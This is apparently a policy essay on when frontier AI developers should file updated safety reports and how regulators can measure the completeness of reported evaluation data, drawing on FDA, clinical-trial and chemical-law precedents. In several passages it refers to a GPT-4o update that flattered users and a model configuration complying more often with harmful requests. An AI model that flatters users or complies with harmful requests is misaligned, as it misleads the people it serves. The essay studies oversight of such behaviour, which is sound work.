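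Lawmakers could still borrow the idea and require a new report once the original developer had added a certain share of computing power. The developer knows that share before it runs any tests, and an inspector can check it against computing records. The rule would catch the long training runs that are most likely to produce new capabilities, but it would miss a new tool, a relaxed filter and almost certainly an update like GPT-4o's. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch ten training examples would mean requiring a report for every update.

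A developer could avoid the threshold by splitting one long training run into several updates, so the rule should count all the computing power used since the last full report. This should include computing power spent on generating training data. Otherwise a developer could have another model write millions of worked solutions and report only the short training run that uses them.

### A measured change in capability

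A trigger based on test results catches a gain in ability whatever its source, including an improvement in training methods that takes little compute. It misses anything that nobody tests for, as happened when OpenAI's launch tests did not check for flattery. The tests should therefore cover behaviour as well as ability, with a fixed set of questions on refusals, deception and similar tendencies.

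A developer could avoid reporting through its choice of tests and settings. If the old version already scores 97 per cent on a test, no new version can improve by 5 points, so a developer that relied on that test would never have to report. It could also test the new version at low effort or with a small token budget, which the previous section showed can hide much of what a model can do. The rule should require developers to use the same settings as in the last report, or stronger ones, and tests that have become too easy should be replaced.

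Some false alarms will also occur by chance, as they would in comparisons between configurations. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Repeating any test that raises an alarm before writing a report would remove most of these.

### A change in safeguards or tools

The case of the Boeing 737 MAX supports a trigger based on what a system is allowed to do. The aircraft's flight-control software included MCAS, a function that could push the nose down. In the early design, MCAS acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-forces, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could act without high g-forces and move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated.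 Dominic Gates (2019) reported in the Seattle Times' *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* that the safety analysis sent to the FAA still gave the 0.6-degree limit. In both crashes described earlier, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing told the newspaper that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that although FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An updated report should therefore go to everyone who relied on the original, with the changes marked.

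The MAX is an imperfect precedent, since Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft. The report went out of date before release, as an AI model's report can when the developer tests one checkpoint and releases another. A corrected number also might not have prevented the crashes, because the design depended on one sensor and on optimistic assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But the case shows how much a function can change while keeping its name. An AI developer makes a similar change when it lets a model that could only suggest commands start running them.

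A trigger based on changes to safeguards and tools would catch that change on the day it happened. But it would miss retraining that changes the model's behavior while leaving its filters the same. With GPT-4o, it might have missed the faulty update and then caught the new instructions OpenAI wrote to repair it.

It could also produce many reports about trivial changes. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a change that Anthropic announced two days after releasing Claude Fable 5. After criticism for quietly downgrading some requests on national security grounds, the company agreed to tell users when it did so. Users had good reason to want this, but a dated line in a public log would be enough to record it.

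A rule could require full reports only for new kinds of tools and looser safeguards, and let developers log other changes. Some developers would then call a looser filter a bug fix, or leave customers to attach a risky tool themselves. Developers could reduce the mislabeling by running the old and new filters on the same harmful requests and publishing both results. The rule should also treat any tool the developer officially supports as if the developer had supplied it, even when customers attach it themselves.

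### A fixed interval

A report every six months catches slow changes that set off no other trigger. But a change made on a random day will go unreported for three months on average. A problem that begins and ends between two reports, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that customers had for only a few days, may never be reported at all.

Fixed dates also let a developer loosen a safeguard the day after one report and restore it shortly before the next, so each report should cover the whole period, not just the last day of that period. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy took account of changes in capability as well as time. It called for a new full assessment after a large measured gain in capability, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

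### Four changes to the invented model

Suppose the invented developer makes four changes after its release on 1 May 2028, and the law requires a new report if any of the four triggers is met. The compute threshold is one third of the compute used in the original training.

| Change | Compute | Capability | Safeguards or tools | Next six-monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July: retraining with 0.1% more compute; A's compliance with harmful requests rises from 0.2% to 2% | No | No | No | 1 November |
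| 1 August: C can send emails without asking the customer | No | No | Yes | 1 November |
| 1 September: retraining with 40% more compute; hacking scores rise sharply | Yes | Yes | No | 1 November |
| 1 October: the developer relaxes B's filter because it blocks too many harmless requests | No | No | Yes | 1 November |

The July change is the worrying one because it more than triples the use-weighted rate, from 0.465 to 1.545 per cent, with the same shares of use as before. Only the six-monthly report would show the increase, after customers had used the faulty version for four months.

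No single trigger is good enough, and even all four would catch the July change late. A better rule would require the developer to log every change publicly and run a short, fixed set of capability and behaviour tests on every new checkpoint before release. A result outside a stated margin would require a full report before customers get the new version. The other triggers would stay as a backup. Legislators or the agency should set the margins, because a developer that sets its own would be as free as it is now to decide when to report. Developers could still choose stricter margins.

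### Approving changes in advance

Frequent updates are a problem for medical regulators too. A company that makes AI software for finding bleeding on brain scans may want to retrain it every few months, and applying to the FDA each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve "predetermined change control plans". In its application, the company describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

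The plan might allow the company to retrain its software on images from a new type of scanner only if accuracy on a fixed set of scans stays above an agreed level. The plan would not cover a version that looks for tumours, because the software must keep its original purpose. FDA guidance recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The invented developer could file a similar plan with its report on 1 May. The plan might allow monthly retraining with up to 1 per cent of the original computing power. Each new checkpoint would have to comply with no more than 0.5 per cent of harmful requests in A and B, and 1 per cent in C, and gain no more than 3 points on a hacking test. The July version would fail because its compliance rate is 2 per cent, so the developer would have to fix it or file a new report before releasing it.

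Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. The scan software does one task, and doctors can determine the right answer for each image. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so its plan can only include the tests that someone thought of. OpenAI could have written a careful plan for GPT-4o and still left out a test for flattery.

The states also have no agency that approves frontier models, so a developer might write a change plan that permits nearly everything. But California law would bind a developer to any specific limits it put in its framework, so change plans would be worth having even before an agency could approve them.

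### When the test is wrong

A reported score can become unreliable even when the model hasn't changed. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected edition after errors turned up in 42 per cent of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks, had flaws that made some scores too low and others too high. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only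 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which inflates their scores. Readers therefore can't correct an old score by a fixed amount.

Neither benchmark directly measures a catastrophic risk, but Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version has changed enough to need a full assessment. If it compared an old score on the uncorrected problems with a new score on the corrected set, it might mistake the effect of corrections to the test for a change in the model, or miss a real gain.

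The Code covers this situation because its grounds for updating a Model Report include developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations (Samwald et al.). The state laws don't cover it, since nobody has modified the model. A developer that published a wrong score in good faith has probably not broken those laws, but repeating the score after learning of the error would be harder to defend.

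Most errors of this kind need only a dated correction beside the original score. A full new report makes sense if the corrected result changes the conclusion about a serious risk. Developers should keep the model's answers as well as its scores, so they can regrade them without rerunning the test on a version they may no longer offer.

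## Measuring how complete the reported data are

Correcting a wrong score helps readers only if the report contained the score in the first place. To find out how much a report leaves out, an agency can draw up a table with a row for each required field and a column for each configuration, and repeat it for each reporting period. Each box is a cell, and completeness is a simple fraction:

completeness = reported cells ÷ required cells

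Suppose a rule requires the invented developer to report ten fields for each configuration at release: its settings, its safeguards, its hacking score, its biology score, its rate of compliance with harmful requests, how often it deceives users, the token budget for the tests, the scoring method, the outside testers and the test dates. The developer has four configurations, so a full report has 40 cells. It fills in all ten fields for A, the most used configuration, but only the settings, safeguards and compliance rate for each of the others.

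| Configuration | Share of use | Cells filled | Completeness | Contribution to the weighted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 60.0 points |
| B | 25% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7.5 points |
| C | 14% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 4.2 points |
| D | 1% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0.3 points |
| Whole report | 100% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 72.0% |

The report is 47.5 per cent complete if every cell counts equally, and 72 per cent complete if each configuration is weighted by its share of use. The weighted figure would have been 86 per cent with the developer's forecast shares, the only ones available on release day.

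### Why one percentage is not enough

The weighted figure is a good guide to how much customers can learn about the product they are probably using, but D barely affects it. If the developer deleted everything about D, the weighted figure would fall only from 72 to 71.7 per cent, although D accounts for about 17 per cent of the use-weighted failure rate. The plain figure would fall from 47.5 to 40 per cent.

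The plain figure can mislead too. A developer that reported everything about B, C and D and nothing about A would score 75 per cent on the plain figure but 40 per cent on the weighted one, because A accounts for most use of its model. An agency should therefore ask for both figures, and could also set a minimum level of completeness for every configuration.

Both figures give every field equal weight, although filling in a configuration's settings takes minutes and testing its knowledge of biology can take weeks. A large developer in California that published the seven basic items but none of the four risk summaries would therefore score 64 per cent without having reported anything about safety. A list of the missing fields should go next to the percentage.

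A developer can also raise its score by leaving configurations out of the table. If the invented developer did not disclose D, the table would have 30 cells, 16 of them filled, and completeness would rise to 53.3 per cent. The agency needs to check the list of configurations against a separate source, such as the developer's price list or billing records.

### How to count a blank

Some cells are blank for good reasons. A model that can't browse the web has no result for attacks hidden in web pages, and a developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used. Wan and colleagues give a company credit in their transparency index if it says it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it. This seems fair, but a developer could then get a perfect score by explaining blanks instead of filling them. It would be better to count explained blanks separately,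 so that a report might be 70 per cent reported, 10 per cent explained and 20 per cent missing. A field the developer lawfully redacts would count as reported in the agency's copy and as an explained blank in the public one.

If a developer leaves a field blank, nobody else should fill it with an estimate. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which sets out the principles behind the *Evaluation Cards* project, treats an absent field as "a claim not made" and leaves it visibly empty. An estimate would hide the developer's failure to report, even though it might well be more useful to a reader than a blank.

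An agency should record both how much of the required data a developer eventually files and how much it files on time, because a late report on a dangerous configuration may be useless to the people who relied on that configuration in the meantime. If a developer owes the same 40 cells every quarter and skips one quarter, its data for the year are 75 per cent complete. If it files the missing table six months late, its data are then 100 per cent complete, but only 75 per cent were on time.

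### Complete but wrong

A developer could fill all 40 cells with invented numbers and score 100 per cent on both measures. Honest mistakes don't affect completeness either. OpenAI's first health scores for GPT-6 Astra came from the wrong configuration, and correcting them didn't change the number of filled cells.

The agency can check a sample of the data to find out whether they are true. If four of the 40 cells in a full report are false, an inspector who properly checks ten cells at random has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one false cell. Ten checks could still be expensive if each requires repeating a long test, so the inspector might start with the records behind each number.

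Comparing results from different organisations is cheaper, but few results can be compared. *Evaluation Cards* finds that 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark in its collection have results from only one party. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, and the organisations may have used different settings, so a difference doesn't prove that anyone published a false number. But a reader who saw only one organisation's score would not know that another's differed.

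### What studies of AI reporting have counted

Four studies give some idea of how complete current AI reporting is. *Evaluation Cards* collects test results from public databases and leaderboards and uses a program to check which fields are filled in. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scores 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on each of nine components. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to write short standard summaries for three models and noted what information they couldn't find. The latest edition of the transparency index by Wan and colleagues (2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators.

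| Study | What it examined | Main result | Most often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Cards* | About 102,000 results for 5,816 models | 96.5% of model-and-measure combinations lack at least one basic test setting | Maximum answer length (95.6%); temperature (93.9%) |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 | Average score of 0.86 out of 2 | How the testers were chosen and paid; what access they had |
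| Dhar and colleagues | Three models | No overall count | The ability tested; the scoring measure; how testers worded the questions |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Average of 27% on resources for building models, 46% on the models and 49% on their use | Training data, computing power, use after release |

The percentages measure different things, so averaging them or using them to rank the studies would be misleading. But all four studies find large gaps, which is fairly strong evidence that voluntary reporting leaves out a lot.

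### Missing test settings

Settings are missing most often from tests of agents, where they probably matter most. *Evaluation Cards* checks the results of these tests for the plan the agent followed and the limits it worked under, and finds neither in any of them. So a reader can't tell whether a low hacking score came from a weak model or a small token budget.

In the same data, developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside parties did. Both had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the outside parties supplied 16.6 per cent of the settings on average, and the developers supplied 0.0 per cent.

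The zero probably understates how much developers disclose, because the system cards of large developers do give some settings. Someone copying a score into a database can easily leave out a setting given in a footnote. Users of the database lack the settings whether the developer or whoever copied the score left them out, but a legislator should not conclude from this figure that developers never disclose them.

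The project's figures for benchmarks also require caution. The median benchmark has entries for 10.7 per cent of a 28-field form, or about three fields. Many of those fields cover the benchmark's purpose and limitations, and the project fills them from a separate set of automatically generated records. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching record, so the median is low partly because that set doesn't yet cover most benchmarks.

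Dhar and colleagues worked by hand, so they could see which information was missing or had to be found elsewhere. One of their three models was OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which emphasizes openness, but they still had to check other papers and benchmark websites to find out which measure some scores used. Of the nine ability tests in their summary, only three had a result for questions asked without worked examples, the format they wanted to use for comparing models.

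OLMo 2's safety result was a single average of 80.6 across six sets of tests. Counting filled cells would mark that field as complete, but the average could come from six similar scores or from five scores of 95 and one of 8.6. To get all six results, a rule would have to require a separate cell for each.

### Who did the testing

The reports that Staufer and colleagues read usually explained what the testers had tested and how, with average scores of 1.25 and 1.15 out of 2. They gave much less information on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process, including how the company chose and paid the testers (0.15). Only three of the 20 reports gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

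These gaps affect how much weight a reader should give to a good result. A finding of no problems is much more reassuring from an outside tester who had two months with the model's safeguards off than from one who had two days with a heavily filtered product.

None of the 20 reports explicitly stated which changes, such as further training or a new tool, would make its findings out of date. Stating them would also help settle when a new report is needed, because the developer would have named the relevant changes before it had any reason to play them down.

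Like the cell count, the scores measure how thoroughly a report describes the testing, not how good the tests were. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for that component. The sample is also small, and all 20 reports came out before California's act. But scores varied widely within one company. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44, so checking each report is better than relying on a company's reputation for openness.

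### The cost of searching

Counting what a company has disclosed is hard when the information could be anywhere. For six companies that didn't submit their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched websites, papers and model cards by hand and had an AI agent search them too. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to read everything it found.

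Companies could then respond to their draft scores. Between the first draft and publication, the average score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. Some of the gain came from new disclosures, and some from corrections or clarifications of old ones. Researchers who skipped this step could easily have mistaken gaps in their own search for omissions by the companies.

Selection bias is a smaller problem. Ten of the 23 companies approached, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, refused or never replied, so they have no score. If those ten are more secretive than the rest, the average for all 23 is lower than the reported average.

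No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

A legally required form with fixed fields, filed in one place, would remove most of the searching. A blank would also be unambiguous, because it would mean the developer had left that field empty.

### No count yet for California

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the act's required items California's transparency reports include. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) instead scores the act's text against ten governance principles on a four-level scale, and finds only partial or vague agreement. It also argues that the act has developers disclose their intentions to the public, whereas the principles call for verified compliance. That is a reasonable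 criticism of the act's requirements, but it doesn't show whether developers are meeting them.

One researcher could do the count, since each report from a large developer has 11 items to look for. It is harder to decide whether a vague sentence about risk counts as a summary of an assessment, so two people should score each report separately. Wan and colleagues did this for every indicator, agreed on 89.4 per cent of their first scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

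### Clinical trials and the one-year deadline

Medical research has a much longer record of compulsory reporting. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, good or bad, on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main data collection.

Researchers first have to work out which trials the law covers. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of them, including observational studies and early drug trials, are exempt. Dividing the number of reports by all 500,000 would make compliance look far worse than it is.

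*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 13,327 trials that the reporting law probably covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covered, what they had to report and when. Later counts describe compliance under that rule. Most recently, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered.

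| Trials | What the count measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ended 2008–2012 | Results within 12 months | 13.4% |
| Ended 2008–2012 | Results by September 2013 | 38.3% |
| Due 2018–2022 | Compliance, by year | 37.5% to 40.9% |
| Past the deadline in 2026 | Any results, on time or late | About 70% |

The last figure includes late results and the yearly compliance figures don't, so it isn't evidence of a sudden improvement. On-time reporting improved greatly after the early years, but it seems to have leveled off at around two trials in five.

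Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. The 2017 rule allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, or $12,103 after inflation according to the University of Oxford. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations* cites an estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, calling the reminders an extra chance to comply before it considered further action.

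Resources also affect how well organisations report. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, notes that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres, and suggests that having dedicated regulatory staff helps. European Pharmaceutical Review puts the on-time rate for sponsors with little experience at only 21 per cent. In resources, frontier AI developers are more like large drug companies than university hospitals. They are also few enough that an agency could telephone each one that misses a deadline, so they will probably do better than two in five.

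Trials run after a drug's approval are a more worrying precedent for AI, because safety results were reported less often than results on whether the drug works. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described a study of such trials that regulators had required or companies had promised. Results were on ClinicalTrials.gov for 76.3 per cent of completed trials overall, 88.9 per cent of those testing whether a drug works and 65 per cent of those testing its safety. The study covered only about 76 completed trials, so the gap could be partly chance. An agency still has reason to count safety fields separately, in case developers report what their models can do more often than how they fail.

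### Test data for new chemicals

American and European chemical law both require a company to submit information before it starts making or importing a new chemical in quantity, but the required information differs.

In the United States, a company must send the EPA a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days before it begins producing a new chemical. The notice must include any safety data the company already has, but the company doesn't have to run tests first. The EPA estimated that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data, according to a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office. Congress strengthened the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production begins, and it can order tests more easily. The 15 per cent figure may be out of date, but notices still don't have to include a standard set of tests.

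The EU's REACH regulation does set standard tests. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide basic data, such as whether it irritates skin or is toxic to aquatic life. More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company whose sales increase may therefore have to provide more data later, which makes REACH partly production-timed even though the first registration comes before sale.

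REACH registrations also have gaps. Companies can fill a field with data on a similar chemical, or with an argument that a test is unnecessary, and some of these substitutes are poor. German federal agencies examined registrations for high-volume chemicals and found that roughly a third did not meet the data requirements.

An American notice with no tests can be 100 per cent complete, because the law required none. A European registration that lacks two of 12 required tests is only 83 per cent complete, but it contains far more information. Completeness is useful for comparing two reports under the same rule, but it is a poor guide to which of two rules produces more knowledge, because a legislature could achieve perfect compliance by requiring almost nothing.

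Some of the gap in test data exists because the two systems cover somewhat different products. REACH registrations include many old chemicals that companies had already studied for decades, while the American notices are only for new ones, which often start at low volumes. The deadline explains very little of the gap, because both laws require the information before full production begins.

### Timing, content and enforcement

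A rule's required content determines which cells exist, its deadline limits which of them a developer can fill, and its enforcement affects how many the developer does fill. It is easy to mistake one of these effects for another.

Suppose the invented developer must report 12 fields for each of its four configurations, or 48 cells in all: the ten fields listed above, the configuration's share of actual use and its failure rate in use. A report on release day can fill at most 40 cells, or 83 per cent, because the data on use don't exist yet. A report after three months of use could fill all 48. But if developers filed these later reports on time only 41 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for clinical trials in their best year, average completeness at the deadline would be 41 per cent, so poor enforcement would lose far more data than the earlier deadline.

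On-time reporting rose from 13 to around 40 per cent, but the deadline was a year both before and after 2017, so the trial figures can't show that a different deadline would change compliance. The National Institutes of Health, which runs the website, told RAPS that the 2017 rule was the likely cause of the increase, because it clarified definitions and set clear dates. That is plausible, though the agency was judging its own rule. The rule also clarified the fines, and researchers were publicly naming late sponsors by then, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

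Pressure without fines seems to have a modest effect at best. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign in which the advocacy group contacted 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors got worse. The group doesn't compare them with sponsors it didn't contact, so the rise may have had other causes.

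The evidence from AI is weaker still. Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only two included instructions for testers to report their access and resources, and few reports contained this information. Eight included requests for information on the integrity of the process, yet the reports covered that even less. Including an item in a framework evidently wasn't enough to get it reported, though most of the frameworks had no force of law and some came out after the reports.

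Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but this may be because open companies are more willing to sign. Outside testers often publish after release and report more settings than developers do, but they also have different habits and less to lose. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing. The safest conclusion is that a later deadline adds the fields that depend on use. There is no good evidence that it makes developers fill in the other fields more fully. Developers can also miss an early deadline, as Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

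### The four combinations compared

The table below compares the two choices of timing and the two choices of unit. The final column gives the maximum number of the 48 cells that the invented developer could fill, assuming that a report from use repeats the ten fields from before release. A report on the whole model has one value for each field, so it can fill only a quarter as many cells as a report on all four configurations.

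| Regime | Data it can contain | Data it can't contain | Most cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, per model | What the weights can do; tests of the configurations the developer chose; planned safeguards; a forecast of total use | Actual use; failures with real customers; separate results for every configuration | 10 (21%) |
| Before release, per configuration | Test results, settings and safeguards for each configuration; forecast shares of use | Actual shares of use; attacks that users invent later; harnesses that customers build | 40 (83%) |
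| From use, per model | Total use; failures and misuse that the developer found; safeguards that users defeated | Which configuration failed; any warning before release; private use of downloaded weights | 12 (25%) |
| From use, per configuration | Each configuration's share of use and observed failure rate; the use-weighted rate; a comparison with the earlier tests | Any warning before release; failures nobody noticed; reliable rates for configurations with very little use | 48 (100%) |

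The fullest report is also the last to arrive, 122 days after release on the schedule in the earlier example.

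## Deciding who sees which details

If a developer published a report with all 48 cells filled, competitors would learn from the shares of use which of its configurations sell, and an attacker could learn from a description of defeated safeguards where to start. But the developer can file details with the agency without publishing them, so a rule can require more data without making all of it public.

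### Matching details to readers

There are four legitimate reasons to keep a detail off the public page. It may be a trade secret, such as how the developer selects and cleans its training data. It may be a security risk, such as an unfixed weakness. It may be dangerous knowledge, such as the correct answers to a biology test, which could help people who want to use biology to cause harm. Finally, it may bury the information readers need, but that justifies only a short front page, not secrecy.

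The table sorts the main kinds of data by what each reader needs to do with them. The public chooses products and challenges claims, a regulator decides whether to step in, and an auditor or outside evaluator checks whether the claims are true.

| Data | Public | Regulator | Auditor or outside evaluator | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, safeguards and test results for each group of configurations | Short summary, with the full table behind it | The full table, in a standard form | Test logs and the model's answers | Readability |
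| Each configuration's share of use | Broad ranges | Exact figures | Billing records | Trade secrets |
| An unrepaired weakness | Nothing until the repair or a fixed deadline | Severity, customers affected, repair date | Enough to reproduce the attack | Security |
| Tests of weapons knowledge | The result and a general description | The result and the case for accepting the risk | Questions and answers, in a secure room | Dangerous knowledge |
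| Internal use | A yearly summary | The full report | Logs and interviews with staff | Trade secrets, security |
| Training data and methods | General categories | Details that bear on a particular risk | Inspection at the developer's offices | Trade secrets |

The regulator gets less detail than the auditor in most rows. It rarely needs a working attack to decide what to do, and a state office that stored working attacks on every frontier model would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

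A developer can sometimes publish a useful figure without revealing the secret behind it. The invented developer could publish its use-weighted failure rate of 0.465 per cent and the separate rates for configurations A, B, C and D, and competitors couldn't work out each configuration's share of use, because many different splits give the same average. With only two configurations they could, because the shares add up to 1, which leaves one unknown to calculate from the average.

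### Redaction and confidential filing in California

California's act lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These are sensible grounds, but the act doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted version to anyone. If the invented developer wrongly blacked out D's compliance rate as a trade secret, the attorney general would probably need a reason to suspect this before demanding the original. The EU AI Office, by contrast, gets nearly everything unredacted from companies that signed the Code. California could easily fix this by requiring developers to file the unredacted copy, or by having an auditor check the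 redactions when even filing that copy is too risky.

Developers send their summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services. The act exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the act doesn't require one about internal use. Anonymity will be hard to maintain with so few developers, because anyone who follows the news would recognise an incident described as "an attack on a company that hosts AI models".

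### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor reviews the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary, and send both to the state agency and the attorney general.

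The Center for American Entrepreneurship, a startup advocacy group, objects in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* that audits without a clear and trusted evaluation framework would be inconsistent and even meaningless. This is partly right, because an auditor needs some standard to judge whether a company's framework is strict enough. But Illinois doesn't ask auditors to judge that, and they don't need agreed science to check whether a company ran an assessment on the date it promised or whether a published score matches the test log.

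Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but accountants work from detailed standards shared across their field. Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubt that AI evaluation is close to having such standards. Anka Reuel of Stanford says that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together.

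The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would separate compliance audits from reviews of whether developers' frameworks are adequate. Large developers would have yearly audits, and very large ones would also hire federally licensed organisations to do the reviews, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary published in November 2026, notes that none of the congressional proposals had become law.

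### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outsiders access sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that its assessors should have "editorial independence".

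Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access would let them see things no system card shows, such as a worrying result the company decided not to follow up.

The two companies were soon arguing with evaluators about who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in at least some of its talks. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the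 right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One proposed remedy is to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. Another is to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once, though an evaluator who has seen only one company can't say whether its practices are unusual.

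Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture might also have trouble qualifying as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, where the auditor must be free of financial conflicts.

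OpenAI had moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A week earlier it had dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

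The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how outside access can work in practice. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged that in drafting and redacting the report they took into account the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

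A legal right of access would largely remove that risk, because a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by cancelling the next visit. To protect real secrets, the law could let the developer object to particular passages on the grounds California already lists for redactions. The agency would make the final decision within, say, ten business days, and the published report would mark every cut.

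### The cost to smaller companies

Critics of disclosure laws worry about the burden on startups as well as leaked secrets. In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault argues that when a law penalises errors, somebody has to check every line of a disclosure. A large company has lawyers for this, while a startup may have to take engineers off its product. If several states require different forms, the startup has to do the work several times, and the market ends up more concentrated. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules. His argument could still be right, though he gives no figures for the cost.

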